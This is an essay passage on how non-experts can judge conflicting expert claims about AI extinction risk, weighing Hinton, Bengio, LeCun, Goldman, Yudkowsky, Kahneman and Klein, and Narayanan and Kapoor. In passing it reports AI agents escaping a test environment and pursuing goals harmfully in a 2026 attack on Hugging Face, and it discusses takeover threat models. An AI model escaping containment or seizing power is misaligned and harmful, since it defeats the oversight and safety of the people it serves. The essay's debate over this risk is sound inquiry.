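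The interviews on frominside.ai have the same problem, and their makers admit it. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, filmed current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. According to the Czech site SMARTmania, Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts, the people who agreed were mostly those with something to say, and safety teams were overrepresented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and had so far published 12, and only one of those 12 speakers, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic.

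Twelve such people would exist whether the danger was large or small, so their number is not much evidence of its size. The videos do show that some serious insiders believe in the danger. Viewers can also weigh the speakers' reasons, and one speaker, Mary Phuong of DeepMind, encouraged them to be suspicious by reminding them that a lab pays her salary.

The BBC just as easily found insiders who think the opposite. It spoke to people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and some in the industry had answered the September warnings with "Lol". Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, argued that there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. Most people who warn about AI don't claim that this is inevitable, so his objection doesn't address their main worry. These sceptics' views should be discounted as much as those of the people in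 Palisade's videos, and for the same reason.

Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and founded a safety research company this year, told the BBC that AI employees didn't suddenly start thinking in September that AI would kill everyone, since people in the industry have discussed the idea for years. If so, the burst of warnings came partly from insiders becoming more willing to speak publicly. An outsider who took it as a sign that they had all just discovered something would be overreacting.

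Hinton passes this test better than Coxon does. Most people asked in 2019 whose opinion on neural networks mattered most would probably have named him, along with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The three had just shared the 2018 Turing Award, and the committee did not choose them for their views on extinction. But they disagree about that risk, so an outsider who wants to defer to one of them still has to decide which.

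### Choosing between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton and Bengio both think AI could be catastrophic. LeCun told *Fortune* on 1 October 2026 that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The article's headline, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), is slightly misleading, because in the text his "zero concerns" are about the recent incidents with rogue agents, including the attack on Hugging Face. He said, much as Huang did, that the agents in that attack had done exactly what people asked and that their test environments had leaked.

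LeCun gave more of his reasons in Seoul on 12 October (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over, because progress happens gradually and in many fields. He thinks that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, wrote about exactly this predicament, in which a novice hears two experts contradict each other and knows too little to judge the subject herself. He listed five kinds of evidence that she might use:

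- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what qualified people think of each one's expertise, including any degrees and prizes
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's record of being right in the past

Goldman accepts that a novice usually can't check the technical steps of an argument. She can notice, however, that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps leaving objections unanswered, which is some evidence of who knows more, though he warns that speed and polish may only reflect good coaching. LeCun does fairly well on this test about the July attack, since he can explain it without supposing anything mysterious. Hinton could reply that we should worry about exactly this kind of system, one that does exactly what people ask in a way nobody wanted. LeCun's remark about current AI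 doesn't answer a worry about future AI, but his remark about gradual progress does address it, because gradual progress would leave time to correct mistakes. Whether progress will be gradual is a technical question that the novice can't settle herself, and LeCun's description of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "deluded" doesn't help her judge it.

The three laureates split two to one, but Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement may add no evidence to the first's opinion. If Bengio were just as likely to agree with Hinton when Hinton was wrong as when he was right, Bengio's agreement would be no evidence, even if he agreed only 80 percent of the time. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

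If an outsider again starts at 5 percent and each laureate is like the expert in the first row of the table, Hinton's warning and Bengio's each have a ratio of 3. LeCun declines to give the warning, which an expert of that kind does with probability 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, so his ratio is one half. If the three judge independently, the ratios multiply to 4.5 and the outsider ends up at 19 percent. If Bengio's warning only reflects Hinton's, they multiply to 1.5 and she ends up at 7 percent. The three men share a lot of history. LeCun joined Hinton's research group after his doctorate, and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. But LeCun's dissent shows that they can still disagree, so a figure between 7 and 19 percent seems fair on these invented numbers.

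A prize that three people won gives no reason to trust one of them over the others. Hinton also has a Nobel, but it was for much the same work. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* points out that the laureates have produced few major papers in recent years, so the researchers who build today's models know more about the details. Coxon may be a better source on those details than the laureates.

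Experts' interests are more useful evidence for a novice. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. LeCun now has his own company, AMI Labs. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, reports that it develops "world models", which learn about the physical world and which LeCun expects to displace language models from their dominant role. He gains if investors believe that language models are limited, and perhaps also if governments regulate AI lightly. In TVN24's *"Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja*, LeCun himself advises people not to listen to chief executives, who have an interest in stressing the power of what they sell.

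LeCun's financial interest in AMI Labs explains less of his view than it may seem to, because he was already dismissing the risk of extinction from AI years before he founded the company. However, he worked at the time for Meta, which also sells AI. Hinton no longer works for an AI company, which counts in his favour, but both he and Bengio have become prominent public voices on AI risk and would find it embarrassing to recant.

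LeCun also accuses the other side of having interests, but his accusations don't fit together very well. He told Forlini that executives who say AI could kill everyone are running the worst marketing campaign imaginable. If that is true, they are speaking against their own interest, which is a reason to believe them. He also shares the suspicion that big companies welcome the regulation such fear encourages. A warning could hurt sales and still help with regulators, but then an outsider can't tell whether it serves the company's interest overall, and she should not discount it much for that reason.

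Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether the prediction was right. All three laureates backed neural networks when most of the field dismissed them, so their shared success can't show which of them to believe now. According to the forum post, they also chose neural networks for their resemblance to the brain, which is probably not why the networks work so well, and none of them foresaw how fast AI would improve in the early 2020s. Hinton has also made forecasts with specific dates, and some of them failed.

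A novice who goes through all five signs has a mild reason to discount LeCun and a two-to-one majority of uncertain value. Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply, argues more pessimistically that such signs won't reliably lead a novice to a better justified judgment. That looks right for the probability of extinction. The signs work much better on a narrow question, such as whether Anthropic has a plan, where position and interest both point the same way.

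In Goldman's strong sense, an expert must have many true beliefs about the main questions in a field, so someone who is largely wrong about them is not an expert, however well he knows the literature. If AI risk is a field of its own, LeCun and Hinton can't both be experts on it in this sense, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Nobody can tell which of them is an expert without first knowing how dangerous it is.

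### Whether a lone warning and a lone reassurance deserve the same discount

The selection problem affects both sides equally. A field of 3,000 will also contain somebody who would call AI harmless whatever the evidence, so finding one reassuring professor provides as little evidence as finding one frightened engineer. The problem doesn't apply to LeCun or Hinton, because people had good reason to ask for their opinions before knowing what they were.

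An advocate can still cheat by choosing a list of experts that favours one side. Two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award are worried about AI risk, but the journal *Science* has ranked Jordan as the most influential computer scientist, and he calls superintelligence science fiction. An outsider should choose a list for reasons unrelated to the the views of the people on it, and then count everyone on it.

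Two experts given equal weight can shift someone's estimate by different amounts, depending on where she starts. If she starts at 5 percent, a warning with a likelihood ratio of 3 adds about 9 points, while an equally strong reassurance, with a ratio of one third, subtracts about 3. She may seem to be ignoring LeCun when her estimate was already too low to fall much further. Someone who starts at 50 percent would move 25 points either way.

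An expert who warns that a disaster is possible may also need to know less than one who says it is impossible. The first has to know of one way it could happen, while the second has to rule out every way, including those that depend on biology or on machines nobody has built. LeCun knows as much about neural networks as anyone, but when he says he isn't worried at all, he is also making a claim about future systems, and he himself hopes to build robots that can do things nobody trained them to do. The burden shifts to the person who warns if he predicts that AI *will* kill everyone, because he then has to be right about every step leading to that outcome and about the failure of everyone who tries to stop it.

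LeCun's strongest point is that current AI isn't clever enough to take control, and Coxon doesn't dispute it. Coxon told CNN that he is scared by the idea of AI making itself more intelligent, not by what the models can do now.

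## The view that arguments should be judged, not the people who make them

Coxon and LeCun disagree about whether a future AI could escape human control. An outsider could examine their reasons instead of comparing the two men. Coxon thinks it could, and his reasons would be just as strong or weak if they came from a stranger without his three years in the leading labs.

### How an argument can replace an authority

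Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years, gave a well-known defence of this position in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each tell a listener something surprising about rocks. The listener believes only the geologist, which is reasonable because so far he knows nothing except who is speaking. Then both give him full technical cases that are equally good. Once he understands them and finds that the references check out, he has hardly any reason left to prefer the geologist.

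Knowing a speaker's credentials doesn't make the quality of their argument irrelevant. Suppose two people make claims about physics to a listener. The first gives a good argument, while the second gives the best argument they have, which is full of leaps of faith. If the listener then learns that both are physicists, or that both are clowns, the first speaker's claim is still much more believable.

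Yudkowsky explains the difference with a causal chain:

truth of the claim → arguments for it → expert's belief

If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who know those arguments tend to believe it. Someone who knows only what the expert believes has to infer that good arguments probably exist, and from this that the claim is probably true. Once she knows the arguments, the expert's belief adds nothing, because it was only evidence that they existed. The argument then "screens off" the expert's belief, which can be written as P(claim | argument, expert) = P(claim | argument).

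Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for 10 percent of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90 percent of the time it is on. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9 percent. If you can hear the sprinkler, the chance is 90 percent, and knowing that it is night doesn't change that.

To put invented numbers on the case of the expert, suppose that good arguments exist for 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. An expert believes a claim 90 percent of the time if there is a good argument for it, and 30 percent of the time if there isn't. An outsider who starts at 5 percent should then move as follows:

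| What she knows about the argument | Her estimate | Her estimate once she learns that the expert believes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 9% |
| It is good | 17% | 17% |
| It is bad | 1% | 1% |

The bottom row is the hardest to accept. If she has understood the whole argument and it is bad, she should stay at 1 percent, no matter how eminent its supporters are.

An argument fully screens off an expert's authority only if the listener can judge every step and the argument includes everything the expert relied on. Yudkowsky admits that this never quite happens. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence, and judging a step may require intuitions that take thirty years to develop. Yudkowsky would believe the same statement about probability slightly more readily from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist famous for his work on the subject, than from himself. But he also found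 a small error in one of Jaynes's books, where the algebra mattered more than Jaynes's experience.

"Slightly" may be too weak. Suppose that when a claim is false despite a good argument for it, the expert has an even chance of knowing a fact that refutes the argument. If he still believes the claim, the outsider in the table should raise her confidence in it from 17 percent to 30 percent. If he doesn't, she should lower it to about 4 percent. So an argument that looks good to an outsider loses most of its force if a real expert has studied it and rejected it. She can ask him what the fact is, and if he tells her and she understands it, she no longer needs his authority.

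Screening off hardly applies to a probability like Hinton's, which comes without a complete argument to examine. The economist Robin Hanson objected more generally, in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, that people rarely give full technical cases and that the arguments they do present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but answered that people usually err by trusting authority too much when they could partly check the arguments. He said his advice fails for global warming, where there are so many relevant observations that someone who tries to check them will do even worse than someone who tries to choose the right authority. The case for AI risk is much shorter, though partly because there is so little data.

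### Disagreement as a sign of an immature field

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply this approach in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They acknowledge that Hinton and more than 300 other AI scientists have warned of extinction, while LeCun and Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, disagree. They ask readers to examine both sides' arguments for themselves. They think the quality of the arguments "mostly speaks for itself" and consider the reasons for the experts' disagreement an afterthought.

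Yudkowsky and Soares argue that experts disagree because AI is an immature field, rather like alchemy. Experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine will behave. Immaturity is usually a sign of safety. When physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near making a nuclear bomb, because nobody can make one without understanding it. But AI companies "grow" their systems through training, and make them more capable every year without understanding how they work inside. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine physicists who could grow bigger and bigger bombs in the same way. If two-thirds of the most decorated physicists warned that the radiation could kill distant civilians and the rest called that ridiculous, few people living nearby would find the disagreement reassuring.

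The field's immaturity could explain why experts disagree about AI risk, which is a good answer to anyone who says the risk can't be serious because they disagree. It is much less help in deciding whether the risk is serious, because an immature field could be just as divided if the worried scientists were wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that disagreement doesn't prove their thesis.

They also make AI researchers look more divided than a fair comparison would. They say practically every scientist in the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe, but that example involves people using a weapon for its intended purpose. AI researchers might well agree as widely that an AI designed to kill people could kill a great many.

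Yudkowsky and Soares add that scientists who dismiss the danger offer little counterargument. A reader who accepts this without checking is relying on authority again. LeCun has given reasons, including the claim that progress will be gradual, and anyone who wants to judge the arguments needs to read his as well.

### Whether a novice can tell a sound argument from a persuasive one

Yudkowsky assumes that Arthur understands the technical arguments he hears, and says that they would otherwise be just "impressive noises". Most people who read about AI risk know far less than Arthur does, and they may not realise it.

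In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) describes a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning that they would accept the conclusion of a valid argument even if they didn't like it. Alexander came to think that lacking this skill can be sensible. Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history in ways that historians reject, had convinced him. Then Velikovsky's critics convinced him, and so did the replies to the critics. He decided that on ancient history his feeling of being convinced was worthless, and that he should believe the professors whatever arguments he came across. He calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness. He still trusted his own reasoning on most other subjects.

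A novice can tell whether an argument convinces her, but not whether it is good. Suppose that good arguments convince her 90 percent of the time and bad ones 75 percent. With the same figures as before, an argument that convinces her should raise her estimate only from 5 percent to about 5.5. If she then learns that the expert believes the claim, her estimate should rise to nearly 10 percent. The expert's opinion is almost as informative to her as if she had never read the argument.

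Alexander could rely on a consensus of professors, but an outsider who gives up on judging arguments about human extinction has no such consensus to adopt. She ends up suspending judgment, as Hardwig and Huemer would advise.

A 2024 commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought that the public now trusts experts too little. He wrote that popular cranks have more practice at debating than experts and often explain things better, while their audiences overestimate their own understanding. A single flaw can also make an argument fail, so a novice who checks nine of its ten steps may still miss the flaw.

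Goldman distinguishes following an argument from noticing who argues better. Someone who follows an argument accepts its conclusion because she has good reason to believe the premises and can see that they support it. Goldman treats handling objections better as one sign of which expert to trust, so someone who relies on it is still judging the experts. Many people who say they judge the arguments are probably judging the experts in this way.

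Experts can be misled by bad arguments too. Mizrahi cites research suggesting that they have much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. Such research weakens the case for deferring to experts, but it doesn't make novices better at finding flaws in arguments.

### What hearing the arguments did to two audiences

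On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series, held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against. Karl von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that 67 percent of the audience supported the motion at the start and 92 percent said they might change their minds. Each speaker then gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of discussion and closing statements.

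The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for the final votes by email. The result was 64 percent for and 36 percent against. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists this as a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

Munk Debates (2023) later claimed that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but the votes show only the net change. If 20 percent had switched to LeCun's side and 17 percent to Bengio's, the totals would have moved by the same 3 points. The debate may also have had no overall effect. Nobody has said how many people replied to the email, and even 500 replies from a random part of the audience would leave a margin of error of about 4 points.

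Two people who followed the subject closely disagreed about which side had argued better. Von Wendt, who takes the risk very seriously and calls himself heavily biased, thought LeCun and Mitchell had far weaker arguments, but a commenter on his post thought they had made the best points. The commenter still moved towards Bengio's position, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell had told him nothing new. Von Wendt also thought that a figure of 10 to 50 percent Bengio had mentioned was the chance of an existential catastrophe. Bengio wrote in to explain that it was the chance of superhuman AI, and that he had got it by asking researchers at a workshop to raise their hands.

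*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports more detailed figures, comparing anonymous survey answers from before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes for questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys and could have their answers matched.

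The main question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that outsiders did little to hinder the companies developing it. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40 to 60 percent range to the 60 to 80 percent range, but the average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered theirs, and 54 gave the same answer.

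Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, meaning that the changes they observed are far more probable if the event tended to raise people's estimates than if those who changed theirs were equally likely to raise or lower them. This is strong evidence about how the event affected the audience, but it is not evidence about AI.

The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate before the talk was about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Half of those who came are missing from the matched results, and people annoyed by the talk may have been less likely to fill in the second survey. Others may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge these problems, and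 Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk.

The event affected newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered theirs, and the average rise was 12 points. They also became much more confident in their answers. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Two people are too few to need an explanation, though Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more out of the counterarguments. One of these was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better at understanding human values.

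The newcomers' larger shift is consistent with both sides of the argument about novices. They may have shifted more because Soares's case is sound and, never having heard it, they had the most to learn, or because it is merely persuasive and they were the least able to see what was wrong with it. To find out which, a researcher would have to give some audiences an equally polished argument with a known flaw and see whether it changed their views less.

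### What an outsider can check for herself

Defenders of judging arguments can reply that a novice doesn't have to check everything. At least three premises of the case for AI risk are within her reach:

- AI systems are becoming more capable. She can give the same task to this year's model and to one from two years ago.
- Their developers can't fully predict what they will do. Companies test a model after training to find out what it can do, and the model still sometimes surprises them.
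- AI agents sometimes pursue their goals in harmful ways that nobody intended. She can read the public reports on the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

Huang and LeCun don't deny the last of these. They disagree with Hinton about whether much more capable systems would try to gain power, and whether people would correct the fault in time. So the premises that an outsider can check most easily are mostly ones she didn't need to check, because these experts don't dispute them.

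A layperson can still ask what an argument would prove if its premises were true. At the Munk Debate, according to von Wendt's summary, LeCun said that rogue AI is no threat because we won't build AI that isn't safe. A listener can recognize this as a prediction about companies and governments without understanding neural networks, and LeCun is no more an expert on those than many people in the audience.

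The other side relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. Another commenter on von Wendt's post accepts the thesis but points out that it shows only that an AI with dangerous goals is possible. The thesis could be true even if developers could easily give AI the goals they wanted. An outsider can see this gap in the argument without training in computer science, and can then look for evidence about how easy it is to give an AI the right goals. Even experts have no direct evidence about systems far more capable than today's.

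## The view that nobody is an expert on this question

AI researchers know much more than outsiders about how neural networks work, but that doesn't necessarily make them better at judging how likely a future system is to kill everyone. People who hold this view point out that experts become reliable through practice, and that nobody has had practice at predicting human extinction. They would treat both Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent and Huang's estimate of zero as the opinions of well-informed amateurs.

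### How judgment becomes expert

The psychologist Gary Klein spent much of his career studying professionals with excellent intuition, such as firefighters. Daniel Kahneman, another psychologist, spent much of his on experiments in which people's intuition went wrong. They expected to disagree about when to trust an experienced person's judgment, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they settled on two conditions:

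- The environment has to be regular enough that signs a person could notice now are a reliable guide to what happens later.
- The person needs a chance to learn those signs, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses who care for very sick newborns meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe some who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers then questioned them about particular cases and found a set of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

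Stock pickers get plenty of feedback but can't learn much from it, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help predict it. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same category. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise is real but develops only under conditions that can be specified.

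People can feel sure of their judgments without meeting the conditions for expertise. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he could predict how each would do in combat. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling just as sure. So neither the earnestness of worried AI researchers nor Huang's confidence is much evidence of who is right.

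### Why nobody has had the practice

Human extinction caused by AI has never happened, so nobody has been able to learn what tends to come before it. It would also involve machines that don't exist yet and decades of politics.

Experts also get little feedback on their estimates of the risk. Suppose again that the risk is constant and totals 10 percent over thirty years. The chance that the first ten years pass without a catastrophe is then about 97 percent, compared with 100 percent if there is no risk, so ten such years would multiply the odds in favour of "no risk" by only about 1.04. Nobody would survive the catastrophe to learn from it, and if it never came, an expert could be badly wrong for her whole career without finding out.

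People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. Similarly, if an AI company releases one model after another without disaster, its staff may come to trust their safeguards, when in fact the models were too weak to do much harm.

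Kahneman and Klein's two conditions apply to intuition, but experts can also calculate. An engineer can work out whether a new kind of bridge will stand before anyone has built one. The conditions are a good reason not to rely on anyone's gut feeling about extinction, but they don't rule out deriving the probability in another way.

### Three ways to justify a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student at Princeton, argue that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that a forecaster has only three known ways to convince a sceptic that an estimate is sound, and that all three fail for this question.

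An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. For AI, people have proposed reference classes as different as the extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that a trend line through the deaths AI has already caused would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe current AI and not the technology people are worried about.

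Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids large enough to cause a global catastrophe, although nobody has observed such an impact. They use records of thousands of small impacts to work out how often large ones should occur, and physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust would darken the sky. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and the behaviour of governments.

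People have tried to estimate the risk, usually by splitting the question into steps and multiplying the probabilities. Small disagreements about each step then become large disagreements about the total. If a catastrophe requires eleven things to go wrong and each has a 90 percent chance, the total is 31 percent. If each has a 70 percent chance, it is 2 percent. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, got 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but stressed that such conditional probabilities can be uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Another writer assigned probabilities to eleven claims and got 37.5 percent. That seemed far too high to him, so he adjusted it to 3.38 percent, then published *My P(doom) is 17.42%* about a year later.

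Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only guess, and guesses vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with unusually good forecasting records) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent for the AI experts and 0.38 percent for the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. The participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

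Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record of good guesses may not justify trusting someone's guess on a different kind of question, because the skill may not carry over. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, her record would be no reason to believe her.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a more technical argument about rare events. They compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same except that she never goes below 1 percent. The second overestimates every risk smaller than that, perhaps by a factor of thousands, but her overall score is barely worse. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of the first forecaster scoring higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. They conclude that a habit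 of overestimating rare risks is impossible to detect.

That conclusion is too strong. The calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, of which only one in a hundred is about a rare event. A test using only rare events would be much faster. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If her forecasts were right, there would be only a 5 percent chance of that result, so she has probably been exaggerating. Researchers could therefore find out who exaggerates rare risks in general. The aliens example is a better objection, because a forecaster who passed that test might still be hopeless on AI.

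The video podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something and doesn't require a reference class. But they don't object to such probabilities in principle, and they largely agree with Scott Alexander that people can sensibly give one for a unique event. They deny that anybody's number for extinction from AI is good enough to justify a law. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of numbers because they let everyone see who has been right about AI progress. They do, but that record helps us judge forecasts of extinction only if people who are good at predicting progress are also good at predicting extinction.

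### What a wild guess can rule out

Hinton doesn't claim to have a method for reaching his estimate of 10 to 20 percent. According to a CNN transcript (2026), when a presenter raised the figure on 12 August 2026, he replied that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". He said there was no good evidence to base one on, because people have never dealt with anything like this before. He had become a little less scared over the past year because of a new idea, that people might create AI that cares more about them than about itself. He had no past cases to learn from, as a nurse does with her patients.

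Six weeks later Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein that the figure was "not grounded on research", as Scribner reports. The two men agree on that, but Hinton has kept using the figure. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that when he called 10 percent reasonable on *Newsnight* in September, he also said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. It is not dishonest to offer a guess and call it one, but people who quote the number as a Nobel laureate's finding give it an authority that he has disclaimed.

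Even a wild guess can be informative if it is vague enough. In a 2025 interview, Hinton said the chance that AI will become much smarter than people and take over is very likely more than 1 percent and very likely less than 99. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* quotes him as adding, "Pretty much all the experts can agree on that." They don't all agree, and the superforecasters' median for extinction was already below 1 percent, although extinction is a narrower event than a takeover.

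A better argument for his range doesn't rely on experts. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the alarming account of AI is right, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if it is right and zero if it is wrong. Her overall estimate is 1 percent. To get it down to 1 in 10,000, she would have to be 99.9 percent sure that the alarming account is wrong. If nobody is an expert on the question, it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure. The argument also works against certainty of doom, because a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent must be almost sure that every hopeful account is wrong.

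A sceptic can reply that one could say the same about aliens landing next year, and nobody should put that at 1 percent. People don't have to take every frightening story seriously just because nobody is an expert on it. But anyone who predicts an alien landing has to explain why aliens haven't come before and why nobody has seen them on their way. Companies are openly trying to build AI that is more capable than people, and their agents have already escaped from a test environment. This is a reason to give the alarming account some credence, though it doesn't determine how much.

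If nobody is an expert on AI risk, reassuring claims lose as much authority as alarming ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say the published estimates of the risk may be vast overestimates, and they give several reasons. For example, people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they leave these out, saying only that they find them less persuasive.

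Narayanan and Kapoor have been more even-handed about news that favors their own view. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some people who found it disappointing became more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal technology", which will spread gradually and remain under human control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the two wrote that they found this strange, and asked how reliable these people's evidence had been if one product could change their minds about the future of AI.

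### The parts of the question that do have experts

Kahneman and Klein thought most professionals are expert at some parts of their work and not at others, which they called fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The question of AI risk divides in a similar way:

| Question | How an expert finds out she was wrong | How soon |
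|---|---|---|
| Can this model break into a computer network? | She tests it | Hours or days |
| Will this test environment contain these agents? | An agent gets out | Days or months |
| Will AI be able to do a certain job by 2029? | The date arrives | Years |
| Would AI far more capable than people try to seize power? | Somebody builds one | Unknown |
| Will AI cause human extinction? | Nobody survives to learn from it | Never |

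Security researchers and people who test models get the kind of feedback the nurses had, so the view that nobody is an expert gives no reason to doubt them when they say that a safeguard failed or that a model can carry out an attack. Hinton said in his CNN interview that the companies had been "a bit sloppy" in containing their agents. Investigators can check that remark against records of what happened, but they have nothing to check his 10 to 20 percent estimate against.

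Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts about AI's progress if the outcome is clear. They mention a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters had given a combined probability of 96 percent. The question was actually about exam performance in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast but think it means little for policy.

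*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) contains a more useful kind of forecast. Kapoor and colleagues wrote the article with the creators of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. They expect AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, unless strong artificial general intelligence arrives first. Both camps will be able to check this forecast and learn something about their own judgment.

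Knowing these parts well doesn't produce a reliable figure for the whole, because the remaining steps still come without feedback.

### Whether a field of experts could form

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, asked in *AI Timelines* (2021) why experts had no robust consensus on when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He answered that no field of experts studied the question. It draws on AI, neuroscience, economics, history and philosophy, and no job or credential covers them all. He thought that relying only on AI researchers would be like relying on solar-power or oil companies to forecast climate change. They have some of the relevant knowledge, but building a technology is different from forecasting its effects.

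Open Philanthropy tried to make up for this by sending its reports to specialists. Economists reviewed the report on economic growth, for instance, and neuroscientists reviewed the one on the brain. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critical check of his article, found that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports.

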